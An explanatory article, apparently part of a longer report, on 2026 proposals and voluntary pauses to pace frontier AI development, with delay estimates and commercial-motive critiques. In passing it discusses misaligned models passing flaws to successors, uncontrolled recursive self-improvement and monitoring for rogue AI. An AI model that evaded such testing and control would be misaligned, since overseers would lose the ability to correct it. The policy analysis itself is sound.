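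Amodei went further in September, proposing three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether it was keeping its promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination might otherwise be illegal. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

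Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law that includes risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and rules for pacing the frontier. He still opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Under the speed limit, a lab that trained a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants the limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds its successor without human intervention or understanding.

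Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, though it may lengthen this. To estimate the total delay, Häggström (2026) supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that Anthropic builds six more generations of Claude between the takeoff of self-improvement and the point where it can no longer stop its AI. If nothing at all happens during each wait, the total delay is 6 × 14 = 84 days. The same calculation gives a total delay of 12 to 18 months for the wait that Amodei wants the law to require, about as long as the delay from a severe two-year slump.

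Both totals are too high, because researchers would keep working with the previous model. In METR's pilot study, a newer model made people 1.8 times as fast. If a lab's whole research programme lost that much speed while it waited, it would lose about 0.44 days of progress for each day of waiting. Over six waits, it would lose about five weeks of progress if each lasted 14 days, or five to eight months if each lasted 60 to 90 days. The real loss could be smaller still, since AI helps a lot with the task METR used.

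A short wait can be useful even if it delays progress very little. It gives people time to test a new model before that model writes code or chooses training data for its successor. If the model is misaligned, the problem is then less likely to pass to the next generation. But fourteen days may be too short for such testing. Højmark and colleagues had to train several versions of a model to hold particular beliefs before they could begin their tests.

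A law binding every American lab doesn't yet have the political support it would need. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Häggström thinks companies should stop on their own anyway, because anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law, including Amodei's view that states should be free to pass stricter rules. But he objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence to set an example on safety, with standards he considers "woefully inadequate".

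### Were the companies slowing down to save money?

Some critics suspected commercial motives. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, pointed out that OpenAI was talking about a voluntary pause while it was short of compute. Astra was so popular that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. OpenAI could use any chips freed by a training pause to serve paying customers, but Siddiqui didn't show that it did this or that it paused for that reason.

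Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI said its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also said it wouldn't charge customers for the extra monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra gave OpenAI's competitors more time to win customers.

Anthropic's choices look more mixed. In August it said it didn't need to slow down, and a month later Amodei called on the whole industry to do so. He attributed his change of mind to the Hugging Face attack and faster progress since the summer. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days but Anthropic adopted 14, which suggests that commercial pressure limits what the company will do alone. Investors don't seem to have minded the announcement much. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early that day, though AI shares were rising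 generally.

Why a company slows down matters for predicting what it will do next, but less for judging what it achieved. If OpenAI had stopped training only because it was short of chips, its engineers could still have used the time to secure its systems. For safety to benefit from a market contraction, companies would have to use the time in a similar way, since every slowdown would have a commercial cause.

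### A planned delay compared with a contraction

Both companies used their planned delays to favour safety work. OpenAI prioritised that work when it reopened its systems, and Anthropic moved people to security. In a contraction, managers worried about revenue would make those choices.

But the planned delays so far have been short. OpenAI's two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total and affected only part of its work. A two-year contraction that halved the pace of progress would delay the frontier by a year. Researchers could get as much from that year as from Anthropic's six-week delay, even if each week were only an eighth as useful to them.

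A contraction would also slow many companies at once, which no lab can do alone. When OpenAI stopped training in September, Google and Anthropic could continue, but a chip shortage could hold back all three.

Voluntary pauses and delays caused by a contraction also end for different reasons. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and Anthropic promised to wait beyond January if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Both companies judge their own progress, so outside evaluators would make the promises more credible. After a contraction, a lab can start its next large training run as soon as it can pay for it, even if the safety work is unfinished.
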